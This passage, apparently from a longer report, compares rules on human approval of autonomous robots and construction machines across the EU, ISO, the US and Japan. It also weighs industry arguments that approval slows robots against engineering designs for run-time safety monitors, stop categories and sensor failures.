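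ISO 17757 is unlikely to require a person to approve each movement, because it covers autonomous machines, which choose their own movements, and leaves remote control to ISO 15817. It may also have limited influence on building sites. The Japanese industry bodies that spoke to the panel named several ISO standards but not this one, and the contractors' federation believed that the only international standard for driverless construction machines was ISO 23725, which covers heavy machines on tyres.

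### The United States

OSHA wrote its construction rules for machines with an operator on board. Its rule on earth-moving equipment, which covers scrapers, loaders, bulldozers, graders, off-highway trucks and similar machines, begins by requiring seat belts. Under another rule, employers may let only employees "qualified by training or experience" operate equipment and machinery. OSHA cited that rule in reply to a 2015 letter about people who drive heavy trucks on construction sites.

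It is unclear how this second rule applies to a driverless excavator. If the site manager who sends the excavator its plan counts as operating it, the employer must make sure the manager is qualified. The same would be true of a person who watches it from an office and can stop it. The rule does not specify whether either of them is an operator, how many machines one person may oversee, or whether anyone has to watch.

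OSHA appears to have no construction rule written specifically for driverless machines. Japan's equipment makers told the labour ministry's panel that they had found no country with laws or standards specifically for remote or autonomous construction work. Employers in the United States still have a general duty to protect workers from recognized hazards. OSHA could in principle cite ISO 17757 when enforcing that duty, as it can cite robot standards, but a contractor would then learn what the law required only after an accident or an inspection.

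Samsami found a similar pattern in American bridge inspection. The federal standards do not mention AI or automation, but they restrict software indirectly by requiring a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and take an active part in the inspection.

California has had a stricter rule, though for farm machines. ISHN's *Equipment makers want Cal/OSHA to change ag equipment regulation* (2018) reports that the rule required an operator to remain at an operator station whenever self-propelled equipment was in motion, although the station could be somewhere other than the usual driving position. The operator did not have to approve each movement. The Association of Equipment Manufacturers, which represents more than 1,000 firms, still petitioned the state to change the rule, arguing that it would cancel many of the benefits of automation.

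### Japan

Japan has the most detailed guidance for automated building sites, but most of it is not law. Its safety legislation sets no duties or licence requirements designed for remote or AI-driven construction machines, and some firms hesitate to use them because they cannot tell what would satisfy the law. The government acknowledged both problems in a regulatory reform plan, which is quoted in the land ministry's (国土交通省) presentation *「機械の無人運転における安全確保等に関する専門家検討会」について*. Before any common rules existed, contractors explained their safety measures to labour inspectors for each project and began work only after the inspectors accepted them, according to the ministry's *建設機械施工の自動化・自律化について*.

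The land ministry then published a standard set of measures, 国土交通省's *自動施工における安全ルール Ver.1.0* (2024). The rules are not binding, and a contractor may replace any measure with another that reduces the risk equally well. They divide a site into three kinds of area:

- In an unmanned area, automated machines work and people normally stay out.
- A restricted area surrounds it, wide enough to contain a machine that behaves unexpectedly. A strong fence or suitable terrain can take its place.
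- In a manned area, people drive machines in the ordinary way, and automated machines normally stay out.

Because trucks still have to collect the soil, the rules allow a relay zone on the boundary, where a crewed truck may enter briefly to load or unload. Nobody may walk there, and the driver must stay in the cab.

The land ministry requires an emergency stop system, preferably with more than one way to trigger it. A machine must also stop automatically if it loses communication with the system that manages it. When the connection returns, someone must check the surroundings before releasing the machine. Starting the engine must not set the machine moving. These steps resemble the manual reset of a factory robot.

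Under the Japanese rules, continuous monitoring of the areas by eye, camera or satellite positioning is "desirable" but optional. A contractor that monitors them must name a person responsible for doing so. The rules also encourage contractors to consider whether the machines need sensors that detect people, but do not require the sensors. European law is stricter on this point, and a machine without such sensors must work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices. The Japanese rules require a boundary that people can recognize, which need not be a physical barrier, and measures to stop machines and vehicles from crossing between areas.

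Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (国土交通省) has since revised the rules. According to its *来年度の取り組み方針について*, the new version makes clear that risk assessment is necessary both when a manufacturer designs the machine and at each site. Requiring both suits machines whose surroundings the manufacturer cannot foresee.

Task approval is common on the sites that use these rules. 国土交通省's *自動施工の取組について*, a progress report from March 2026, lists nine public projects with automated machines in the 2025 fiscal year, up from four the year before. On a beach project in Komatsu, an operator loads a tracked dump carrier with a remotely controlled excavator and then orders the carrier to leave. It drives to the dumping point and unloads without further instructions. On a road project in Okayama, the crew checks that the satellite positioning is accurate and starts a roller, which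 then makes the prescribed number of passes without anyone approving each one.

The progress report also includes a scale of automation on which people may eventually lose this role too. People assign tasks to a group of automated machines at level 3, but a system assigns those tasks at level 4.

The labour ministry's panel, which published its interim report in June 2026, is working towards possible changes in the law. It defines autonomous operation as operation in which people only start or restart the machine, monitor it and stop it in an emergency. In remote operation, a person stays in control, even if software handles some of the movements. One person may operate only one machine remotely at a time but may monitor several autonomous machines. How many depends on the type of machine and the risk. A monitor who takes remote control of one machine must first hand the others to a colleague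 or bring them to a safe stop.

The panel also distinguishes between sites where people and machines mix and zones with controlled access. A controlled zone has to stay in one place for a set period, such as a working day. A circle of 5 metres that moves along with the machine does not count. The panel would judge the danger from three factors:

risk = likelihood that someone enters × likelihood of an accident × severity of the harm

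The first factor depends on the surroundings as well as the barriers. A remote dam site at night needs less protection against intruders than a roadside site in a city. If a contractor wants to rely on the zone as its only protective measure, the panel wants an outside body to confirm that the zone is reliable enough.

On mixed sites, the machine must also detect people all around it, including their posture and movement, and without human help decide whether to avoid them and slow down or stop, according to 厚生労働省's *機械の無人運転における安全確保等に関する専門家検討会 中間とりまとめ（概要）* (2026), the official summary. Monitors and nearby workers can trigger an emergency stop, but the panel treats this only as an addition to the machine's own response.

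These proposals reflect experience with fairly predictable machines. Equipment makers told the panel that autonomous construction machines in Japan use teach-and-repeat, with paths adapted to the site. A learned controller would be harder to assess for a mixed site. The panel plans to consider AI-driven robots in later work. Contractors have already complained that liability is unclear when a driverless machine does something unexpected.

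### The human role under each set of rules

| Rules | Legal force | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from January 2027 | Start the machine, respond to alerts and stop it; hold the control during lifting if a collision is possible |
| ISO 17757 | Voluntary | Keep the machines within their defined environment, with stop systems available |
| US federal construction rules | Binding, but written for machines with drivers | Be qualified if operating equipment; the duties of a remote supervisor are unclear |
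| California's farm rule, as of 2018 | Binding for farm equipment | Remain at an operator station while the machine moves |
| Japan's land ministry rules | Guidance | Plan the areas and check the surroundings before a restart; monitoring is optional |
| Japan's labour ministry panel | Proposal | Start or restart the machine, monitor it and stop it in an emergency |

A contractor could probably still approve each movement, but under the EU Regulation, someone who does this from a distance looks more like a driver using remote control than a supervisor. The machine would then have to meet the rules for remote control, which include stopping automatically if the driver loses control or a validation signal doesn't arrive in time.

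The Japanese proposal could have a larger effect on costs. The panel classes a machine as remotely operated if a person always keeps the initiative and can take over immediately, which probably describes movement-by-movement approval. Each approver could then handle only one machine, while one person could monitor several at a competitor that had dropped such approval. If the proposal became law in this form, firms would have a reason to stop approving movements even if approvals took no time.

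## The industry case: approval makes robots too slow to compete

The commercial argument against human approval is that it makes robots slower and more expensive to run. A robot can begin its next movement as soon as it finishes the last, but a person needs a few seconds to look, decide and press a button. The firm also has to pay that person and may struggle to find anyone to hire. When the person goes home, the robot stands idle until morning, although the firm is still paying for it. A competitor whose robots run unattended gets more output from the same equipment with fewer staff, so it can charge less. Firms that still require approval then have to drop it or lose customers.

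People in industry make every part of this argument, but mostly not about approving a robot's individual movements. Executives object to approving every decision that software proposes, to controlling robots continuously from a distance, and to staffing a plant overnight. A limited search found no manufacturer, robot maker or builder who argues explicitly against approving each movement. They have little reason to, since nobody now requires it for robots in automatic mode.

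### Machines that outpace their reviewers

The bluntest statements concern software agents, AI programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* opens with a system that reviews production plans and supplier constraints overnight. By morning it has a long queue of recommendations, but none has been carried out because a person must approve each one. The manufacturer can claim that people are in control, but it "has created a bottleneck".

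The executives quoted in the article want fewer approvals, but none wants to abolish approval entirely. Will Dutton of the software company UiPath suggests setting thresholds and having people handle only the exceptions, while keeping approval for high-value or commercially sensitive decisions. Dayan Rodriguez of Microsoft wants manufacturers to introduce autonomy in stages and leave critical decisions to people. Rich Campagna of the security company Palo Alto Networks says most customers begin by checking the agent's recommendations, and may later drop approval for one class of decisions once the recommendations have proved sound. These examples involve stock, maintenance and network rules, not the path of a robot arm.

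Eric Brandwine, a vice president in Amazon's security division, comes closest to linking approval with competition, though he was speaking only of software agents. The Next Web, a technology news site, quotes him as saying that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He says Amazon weighs the risk of untested software against "the risk of falling behind". *Why Amazon Hates 'Human-in-the-Loop' AI Governance* (aarhamforensics, 2026) relays his remarks to The Register that he would still use human approval where it is absolutely needed, but not "at high velocity".

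His point applies only partly to robots. An agent can draft hundreds of proposals overnight, more than anyone can read carefully the next day. A robot arm moves real objects and may take several seconds over each, so one attentive approver could keep up with one arm. However, the arm can do nothing else while it waits for approval, whereas an agent can queue a proposal and start on the next.

Approval time adds up in a large fleet. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots, which unload boxes in warehouses, handle about 800,000 cases a week worldwide, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). If a person spent five seconds approving each case, the job would take about 1,100 hours a week, or 28 full-time workers, and the robots would stand idle for just as long in total. That is a substantial cost, but the companies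 running a global fleet might be able to afford it. Approving every movement would take longer, because a robot makes several movements for each box.

Sankaet Pathak, chief executive of the humanoid robot maker Foundation, makes a similar argument about teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. If a company plans to rely on it entirely, he says in Sacra's *Shared Autonomy Over Teleoperation*, "I just don't see them scaling to large fleets." Sacra, a research firm, explains that labour costs would rise almost in step with the number of robots. Requiring a person to approve each movement has the same problem if each robot needs one person's full attention. Pathak still wants people available to handle exceptions. When the robot's model makes a wrong prediction, he says in Sacra's *Human Intervention Powers Humanoid Autonomy*, a human behind the scenes has to step in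 and bring it back to normal.

### Too few workers to spare

Even an instant approval would occupy someone who could be doing other work, and manufacturers expect workers to become scarcer. Roland Berger's *Building autonomous factories to solve the labor scarcity challenge* (2026) cites projections that the working-age population will shrink by 18% in Europe and 24% in China by 2050. The consultancy concludes that labour scarcity will no longer pass with the business cycle. SupplyChainBrain's *Factories Minus People* adds that factory work's reputation for drudgery makes hiring harder, and that many existing unattended plants are in countries with the highest labour costs.

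Managers in China and Germany describe similar changes on the factory floor. At Shenyang Machine Tool, one person used to mind one or two machines at most and load them by hand. Wang Xianchun, who runs a lathe section's office there, told China's state news agency Xinhua that an automated line had raised productivity by 50% (*探访“黑灯工厂”*, 2026). MTU Aero Engines, a German manufacturer, also used to need one employee for every one or two machines. One employee now covers four automatic grinding cells, according to Liebherr, which supplied part of the equipment.

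If that employee had to approve each movement, they would struggle to cover four cells at once, and much of the labour saving would disappear. This part of the industry case is strong because it does not depend on how quickly people decide. It applies much more weakly to task approval, since a job may run for hours after one approval.

But removing approval would not solve the shortage by itself. Bower (2026) writes in *Robots don't run themselves* that as robot projects grow, the limit is rarely the robot and more often the workforce that operates, maintains and adapts it. A firm with few technicians has good reason to keep them off routine approvals, but it will still need those technicians when a gripper wears out or a product changes.

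### Nights and weekends without staff

A lights-out or dark factory is a plant, or part of one, that keeps producing with nobody on the floor. A machine that runs for one eight-hour shift, five days a week, works 40 of the week's 168 hours. Running it continuously would spread its purchase price over more than four times as many hours. If production needed a person's approval to continue, the firm would have to staff those extra hours.

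MTU designed its turbine-blade system around this calculation. The system can run for 66 hours without anyone intervening, enough to cover 2 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday. *Automated airfoil production paves way to the smart factory* (Weidemann, 2022), an article in the company's own magazine, describes the process. A robot clamps an unfinished part into a fixture and loads it into a machine. While the machine measures the part's exact position and then grinds it, the robot prepares the next part. Switching to a different product takes 15 minutes, compared with at least seven hours on a conventional line, so the system can also handle smaller orders.

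Smaller firms also run machines unattended. Fabco-Air, a Florida manufacturer of pneumatic parts, had done so for 18 years when its director of operations, Kevin Cradduck, described the arrangement in Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023). During the day, workers set up many of the machines and check that each job runs properly. The machines then run all night and all weekend. Feeders supply metal bars, robots collect the finished parts, and cameras check their dimensions. The system corrects for ordinary tool wear by itself, and if a tool breaks, it can shut the machine down or set the suspect parts aside.

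At Athena 3D, an Arizona printing company, up to 16 printers used to sit idle after finishing a job at night, until someone came in to change the print beds. A robot arm now changes them, and the company makes twice as many parts, according to a case study by the arm's manufacturer, FANUC. FANUC has a commercial interest in the result, but the explanation is plausible because the printers had been idle waiting for a person.

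FANUC's plant in Japan is the best-known example. Robots there build about 50 robots a day, and by one estimate the plant can run unattended for up to 30 days. Gary Zywiol of FANUC's American subsidiary told Design World that the company switches off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights.

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, says its phone factory in Beijing runs around the clock with no production workers on the floor. The plant can make one phone per second at full capacity, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *‘So much to learn from China!’* (2026). That rate would produce about 31 million phones a year, but Roland Berger estimates annual output at ten million and calls the plant "nearly fully automated".

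### What people still do in a dark factory

People still do a lot of work in these plants, often before or after the unattended hours. At MTU, employees fill the racks with unfinished parts and mount and remove the grinding wheels by hand. Grinding accounts for 95% of the steps in making a turbine blade, so employees change the wheels regularly. When Weidemann wrote, they also did the later processing of finished parts.

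Fabco-Air's workers watch the machines from home on a phone app. In the early years, a machine that stopped at night would phone an employee, who had to get up and drive in. Now the employee can check the details first and may stay in bed if the machine had only two hours of work left. This is supervision by exception, in which the person may take hours to respond and any delay means lost production.

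Other plants have moved the people elsewhere. Xinhua reports that staff at the steelmaker Ansteel's ore-processing plant in north-east China control the whole process from a room 2 km away. Some lines in heavily automated plants still need workers. The appliance maker Gree cut the workforce on one 480-metre assembly line from more than 70 to 20, according to Xinhua's *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (2026). The same article describes a competing line at TCL as unmanned.

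Unattended production works best when a plant makes large numbers of nearly identical parts. Singh (2026) observes in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* that firms with long, predictable runs recover the investment, while workshops with short runs rarely do. A change in the product mix, or a single fixture drifting out of position, can stop production. Software that predicts breakdowns could help, but many installations only display a warning, so someone must be on duty to read it. Roland Berger identifies assembly as the main bottleneck, because products vary and robots have trouble with cables, tubes and packaging.

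Some automation suppliers are cautious as well. Siemens suggests "lights-sparse" factories, which confine unattended work to particular areas. In RTInsights' *Lights-Out Factories?*, an industry veteran named Zornio says he has been hearing about autonomous factories since he began building automation systems in the mid-1980s. He adds that a typical plant now produces much more than it did 40 years ago with about half the people, so firms have gained a lot from automation while still employing people in their factories.

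The robots at FANUC and Xiaomi repeat their motions with very little variation, and people must reprogram them whenever the process changes, according to Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped*. This limits what dark factories can show about human approval. Fabco-Air's machines can run all night because a worker has already watched the same job succeed during the day. A learned controller that improvises a new grip overnight has no such approval. Its owner would gain just as much from the extra hours but would need another reason to trust its movements.

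Some kinds of approval are also possible at night. If an approver can work remotely, a firm might cover its night shift with someone in another time zone. It would still have to pay that person, and the robot would still have to wait for an answer.

### The construction version

Builders emphasise the labour shortage more than speed. The US construction industry needs more than 349,000 additional workers in 2026 to meet demand for infrastructure, according to ForConstructionPros' *Rethinking Construction Safety in the Age of Robotics and Physical AI*. The article argues that the industry's safety record also keeps young people away. It proposes letting machines do more of the dangerous and repetitive work, and presents supervising an autonomous excavator as a more attractive job than digging a trench by hand.

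Remote control can make the work safer without easing the labour shortage. An operator who drives an excavator from a trailer is out of reach of falling debris, but each excavator still needs its own operator. To save labour, a contractor has to put one person in charge of several machines, as on the runway project in Puerto Rico, where one operator oversaw three autonomous rollers. Managing three would be much harder if the operator had to approve every pass of every roller.

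The Japanese labour ministry's panel proposed a limit of one remotely operated machine per person, which would have the same effect. There is little evidence from builders, though. ForConstructionPros describes a skilled operator supervising one excavator and doesn't claim that the operator could handle more. It treats the ability to stop machines instantly as essential wherever people share their work area. The article also warns that machines from different manufacturers have no reliable way to coordinate, which can cause collisions or needless stops. A person overseeing a mixed fleet could therefore face more interruptions than someone watching three rollers do the same job.

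### Rivals who will not wait

The fear of falling behind is usually a fear of falling behind China. Chinese factories installed a record 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026). Installations in the Chinese car industry rose by 38% in a year. Domestic manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots installed in China, although installations of imported robots grew faster that year, by 27% compared with 15% for domestic ones.

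Tangermann's *Western Executives Shaken After Visiting China* describes executives who returned alarmed. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that if the company lost to China, "we do not have a future at Ford". Andrew Forrest, founder of the mining company Fortescue, said he abandoned plans to make electric-vehicle powertrains in-house because of what he saw. He told The Telegraph that there were "no people" and that "everything is robotic". The Indian industrialist Harsh Goenka said of Xiaomi's factory that there was much to learn from China.

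Holger Lösch of BDI, Germany's main industry federation, complains that other regions are already scaling up AI in factories and robotics while Europe debates "responsibilities and paperwork". He is criticizing what he sees as duplicated EU regulation, and he does not mention approval of robot movements.

Neither do Farley, Forrest or Goenka, who are impressed by how many robots Chinese firms use and how few workers they need. Greg Jackson, who runs the British energy supplier Octopus, credits China's highly skilled engineers, and Rian Whitton, an analyst at Bismarck Analysis, points to its shrinking population. So if Western factories are behind, a rule about human approval is unlikely to be the cause. ISO 10218 lets a robot in automatic mode run without approval of each movement, and MTU set up its 66-hour system in Germany.

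The argument from Chinese competition is stronger as a claim about the future. If learned controllers become good enough to assemble varied products, a country that required a person to approve their movements could put its manufacturers at a disadvantage. A Chinese firm that needed no approvals could combine the flexibility of human workers with the long hours of a dark factory. This forecast concerns robots that few factories use yet, and it assumes that robots working without approval would save more than their mistakes cost.

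### Firms that sell human help

Several robotics companies dispute that human involvement is a competitive weakness, and some sell human help as part of their product. Plus One Robotics, which makes robots that sort parcels and unload pallets, connects them to remote workers who help when a robot gets stuck. These workers respond within two to five seconds, and the robot stops for five to ten seconds per intervention, according to the company's *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation*. In a sample of 60 robots, the workers stepped in on 3.8 million of 250 million picks, or about 1.5%. The company says remote help costs a small fraction of sending someone across the warehouse each time.

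Plus One answers three common criticisms of its approach:

- Critics call the remote worker a crutch for poor machine learning. Plus One replies that failures often have several causes, and that some objects, such as a tangled roll of paper among the parcels, turn up too rarely for a model to learn from them in time.
- Others would rather have the robot learn as it works. The company points out that such a robot makes mistakes while it learns, on a customer's production line. Learning may not help with a worn suction cup either, while an experienced operator might recognise the problem and work around it.
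- Local staff could fix the faults. Plus One agrees that this makes sense for a single robot with someone nearby, but in a very large warehouse with hundreds of robots, the walking time adds up.

The company's chief executive, Erik Nieves, also rejects the prediction that factories will do without people. In *The ‘Dark Factory’ Myth* (2026), he writes that most manufacturers are automating selectively and keeping people for supervision and quality control. In an earlier article, *Exploring the Persistent Dominance of Human-Centered Automation in Robotics* (2024), he argued that robots might eventually respond correctly about 99.9% of the time, but only after years of experience with unusual situations. Nieves has a product to sell, and his forecast that oversight will always be essential is much harder to support than his description of factories today.

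His company's figures fit the industry case better than its slogan might suggest. Plus One's robots make more than 98% of their picks without human help, so the company is defending supervision by exception, as Pathak does. Neither offers customers a robot that needs human approval for every movement.

Human help can even get a firm to market sooner. Robotics startups are under pressure to show investors a working product, and teleoperation is becoming a "strategic lifeline" for them, according to ABI Research's *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures*. A startup with people on call can put robots to work while a competitor is still trying to make its own fully autonomous. ABI Research also expects that firms could eventually hire these helpers in other countries, which would make each intervention cheaper and weaken the argument that human involvement costs too much.

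## The engineering case: limits and stops instead of approvals

Many safety engineers would also let a robot work without a person approving each movement, but mainly for safety rather than to cut costs. A limit that the robot cannot exceed protects people even when nobody is paying attention, while an approval protects them only if the approver notices the danger and refuses in time.

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* applies this view to robots that run on AI. The article argues that AI may choose the route, but the systems that prevent collisions must be independent of it and follow "defined, verifiable logic". In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, who runs the Italian humanoid maker, similarly distinguishes a machine that is "clever on average" from one that is safe in the worst case. A human approver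 who misses one dangerous movement in twenty doesn't meet the worst-case standard either.

### Why supervision ranks low

Safety engineers choose protective measures in a set order, known as the hierarchy of controls. OSHA explains that robot standards use a three-step version:

1. The designer removes the hazard, for example by choosing an arm too weak to injure anyone or by rounding off a sharp gripper.
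2. The integrator guards against the remaining hazards with fences, scanners and interlocks.
3. The employer deals with whatever is left through procedures, training, supervision and protective equipment.

Human approval belongs to the third step. OSHA's list of measures for employers includes supervision and permit-to-work systems, under which workers need formal permission before starting a dangerous job. The hierarchy ranks these measures as least effective, and OSHA wants employers to use them only after exhausting design changes and safeguards.

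A fence works the same way on every shift, but supervision depends on people who may be tired or in a hurry. OSHA warns that workers under pressure to resume production may skip a startup step or fail to notice where a colleague is standing. The agency says the most common problem is that people become so familiar with an installation that they put themselves in danger. Workers also confuse directions, so someone facing a robot arm may tell it to move left and see it move right. An approver who reads "move left 40 cm" on a screen could make the same mistake.

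Approving a movement in advance avoids the reaction delay of a person with a stop button, but the approver has to predict where everyone will be while the arm is moving. A colleague may step forward a second after the approver gives approval.

OSHA accepts that the lowest-ranked measures are sometimes the best available, as when protective clothing guards against heat. The hierarchy is also mainly a guide to which measure to rely on, so it gives engineers a strong reason not to replace a scanner with a human approver, but little reason to think that adding an approver alongside the scanner makes anyone less safe.

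### A separate safety layer

Engineers cannot see in advance every movement a learned controller will make, and *VLPSA* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, notes that such controllers have no formal guarantee of safety. Training can make a controller safer, but many engineers prefer to put a second, much simpler program between the controller and the motors. This run-time monitor checks each movement the controller proposes, then allows it, changes it or stops the robot.

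The monitor is easier to trust than a learned controller because engineers can check it more thoroughly. OpenVLA-7B, a learned controller that researchers often use, has about seven billion parameters, and nobody can check all the ways they might combine. A monitor may only have to compare a few measurements with fixed limits.

*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind for workspaces that people and robots share. The monitor assigns one of four risk levels based on the distance between the person and the robot, the robot's speed, the contact force and any emergency signal.

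| Risk level | What leads to it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nobody is near, and speed and force are within limits | Continue |
| Warning | A person is fairly close, or the robot is moving too fast | Slow down |
| Danger | A person is very close, or the contact force is too high | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Someone or something has triggered the emergency signal | Emergency stop |

The rules also allow a stronger response than the one listed, but the monitor always picks the mildest one allowed. Rashid wrote the program in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about the code. The proofs cover every possible input, not just those someone has tested. They show, for example, that the robot never continues unrestricted unless the risk level is safe. They do not show that the chosen stopping distance is long enough or that the sensor has measured the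 distance correctly. Rashid has run the monitor on seven written scenarios but not yet on a physical robot.

A monitor also has to keep working when the controller fails. Halos for Robotics, which the chip maker NVIDIA launched in June 2026, includes a design that runs the final decision logic on a separate safety processor. This processor has its own power, clock and connections, and is physically isolated from the main AI hardware. The first robot to use Halos is Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, according to Payne (2026), in *NVIDIA Halos safety system for IIoT physical AI*.

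### One movement, step by step

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) works through an example in which a mobile robot in a warehouse aisle is told to drive to a particular pallet.

1. The learned controller proposes driving ahead at 1.2 m per second.
2. The monitor calculates how much room the robot would need to stop, using d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m. Here v is the speed, τ is the delay before the brakes act, a is the braking deceleration and m is a safety margin. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 m.
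3. The monitor compares this with the space that the sensors can confirm is clear. Something blocks part of their view, so they can confirm only 0.8 m.
4. The proposal fails the check. The monitor can block it or reduce the speed. At 1.0 m per second the robot would need only 0.76 m, so it could go ahead at that speed.
5. The system records the proposal, the measurements and the decision, so that investigators can reconstruct them later.

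The monitor can also switch to a backup action, such as a planned safe stop, or refer the decision to a person. The controller then proposes its next movement, and the cycle repeats. A computer needs far less than a millisecond for this arithmetic, so the robot loses almost no time.

The calculation treats the obstacle as stationary. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m per second would cover another 1.6 m before the robot stopped, so the separation formula in the robot standards requires much larger gaps. Engineers can also set fixed speed limits. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AIBased Mobile* (2026) limits a mobile robot to 1.0 m per second within 2 m of a person and 0.5 m per second within 1 m. Under those limits, the robot in the aisle would have to slow to 0.5 m per second if the object 0.8 m away might be a person.

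An arm needs checks on its position as well. The monitor in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) keeps the gripper clear of nearby objects. It changes each proposed movement as little as possible and triggers an emergency stop if it finds no safe version. But the arm's elbow, or a long pipe in the gripper, can hit someone even when the gripper itself is well clear. *VLPSA* covers the whole robot and the objects it is holding.

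### Why stopping is not always safe

For a fenced arm that is holding a small part, stopping is nearly always a safe response. In other jobs, stopping halfway can create a new danger:

- A robot that freezes while lifting a steel beam leaves the beam hanging over anyone who walks underneath. Cutting the power may be worse if the gripper needs power to hold on. OSHA warns that an arm can drop onto a worker when a hydraulic line loses pressure.
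- A robot that stops partway through a weld leaves a joint that may look finished but carry much less weight. Nobody is in danger until someone loads it.
- A humanoid may fall if it loses power. Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. EHS Today adds that a flat battery could have the same effect, beside a worker or an exit.

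Engineers already distinguish between three ways of stopping a machine. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop leaves the power on as the machine holds still. If a robot were lifting a beam, a category 2 stop would keep the gripper closed but leave the beam in the air.

Gill-Lakhowal proposes approved exit states, which are conditions in which the machine can safely remain, for example with the beam on the ground, the weld complete or the humanoid sitting down. For each stage of the job, the team decides in advance which exit the robot should take if it loses permission to continue. Existing industrial standards, such as ISA-88 for batch processes and PackML for packaging machines, may already define some exits, but the team has to check that they cover every stage. Gill-Lakhowal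 recommends withdrawing permission at random moments during testing and comparing the robot's behaviour with the plan. The team should also document how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the exit.

Firms that keep human approval also need exit states. If an approver withdraws permission while a robot is holding a beam in the air, that alone doesn't make the situation safe. Someone must have already planned where the robot should put the beam, so this part of the engineering case depends on human judgement at the design stage.

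What a robot does after its safety monitor rejects a movement can affect output as well as safety. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, simulated an arm carrying a conductive object past a charged battery, which could short-circuit if the object came close to both terminals at once. After a rejected movement, the share of completed tasks was 28 to 30 percentage points lower when the arm held still than when it moved away from the danger. Holding still did not reduce the hazard either. Two other responses, which stayed as close as possible to the controller's original command, left more danger than moving away did. Monitors designed to interfere as little as possible, as in *Your Model Already Knows*, may have the same problem.

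Bivans thinks today's safety layers stop robots too often. These layers have little information about the robot's surroundings and goals, so they are set for the worst case and restrict movements that would have been safe. He wants a middle layer that uses this context to slow or reroute the robot instead of stopping it. His company sells robot safety systems, so he has an interest in the upgrade. A layer that uses context would also be much harder to verify than a handful of thresholds, and the main advantage of a separate monitor is that it is easy to verify.

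### Safe movements in the wrong task

Limits on speed, force and distance can prevent collisions, but a robot can stay within them while doing the wrong job. For example, an arm that moves slowly and uses little force could fit the wrong part to thousands of car brakes without triggering its safety monitor.

In 2018, a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital, according to EHS Today. The robot had done what its designers intended, but its safety system did not account for what it was carrying. The battery hazard that Cao and colleagues studied is similar. The arm had an ordinary instruction, and the object could create the hazard without touching anything, so a contact-based monitor would have missed most of the dangerous events.

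The equations behind many monitors can keep a machine within a safe set of positions, but Or acknowledges that they do not determine whether a command makes sense or whether the site's rules allow it. Gill-Lakhowal likewise notes that a safe action can still be unauthorized.

EHS Today recommends assessing the risks of each site before the robot arrives, and reports that Part 2 of R15.08, the American standard for industrial mobile robots, now requires this. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that Part 3, which covers the duties of companies that use the robots, followed in September 2026. A site assessment works well for a robot with a fixed job but less well for a learned controller that handles whatever comes off the truck, because the assessors have to anticipate hazards such as cans of bear repellent before they arrive.

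Engineers can also program the monitor to guard against a known hazard. Cao and colleagues wrote a rule that rejected any movement bringing the object too close to both battery terminals. The danger depended on the layout, however. With the battery at bench height, the arm carried the object over the terminals and never brought it within 35 mm of both at once. When the researchers raised the terminals into the arm's path and used a different object, that object touched both terminals in 4 of 192 runs. An assessor who had studied only the first layout could reasonably have left the rule out.

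*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates a more flexible option, a monitor that accepts rules in ordinary language. A supervisor could then forbid the robot from carrying liquids over electrical equipment, and would not have to wait for an engineer to write new code. But this monitor is a trained model, so engineers cannot verify it the way they can verify a few fixed thresholds.

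Learned monitors also make many mistakes. The one in *WAtcher* (2026) takes about 29 milliseconds to predict the outcome of a proposed movement and judge whether it is safe. On movements proposed by the robot's own controller, its average accuracy across safe and unsafe cases was 85.3%. Replacing its predictions with the simulator's exact outcomes raised the accuracy only to 89.9%, so better prediction alone would not eliminate the errors. A monitor that is wrong about one time in seven may be useful as an extra check, but it is far less reliable than robot standards require a safety function to be.

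The last option is to keep a person for this part of the decision. In Or's scheme, an operator can confirm that a command makes sense, and the monitor can refer doubtful cases to a human. A person could then approve the task while the monitor checked each movement. This would fit the hierarchy of controls, because protection from collisions would not depend on the operator's attention.

### Dependence on sensors

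A monitor with flawless logic will still allow a dangerous movement if its measurements are wrong. The system keeps running and shows no sign of trouble, which is why Or calls this a silent failure. In the warehouse example, an outdated map might show 2 m of clear floor where a pallet now stands. The monitor would then allow 1.2 m per second, and the robot would drive into the pallet.

Some newer monitors rely on AI to identify what to avoid. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), one AI model names the hazard and another locates it in the camera image. The monitor then keeps the arm away from that area. If the first model names the wrong object, the monitor will keep the arm away from that object instead of the hazard.

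In the battery simulation, the monitor still worked despite steady errors in its distance measurements, as long as it responded by retreating. A wrong estimate of the carried object's size did more harm than larger, unrelated errors in the positions of the two terminals, probably because a wrong size distorts both distances in the same direction.

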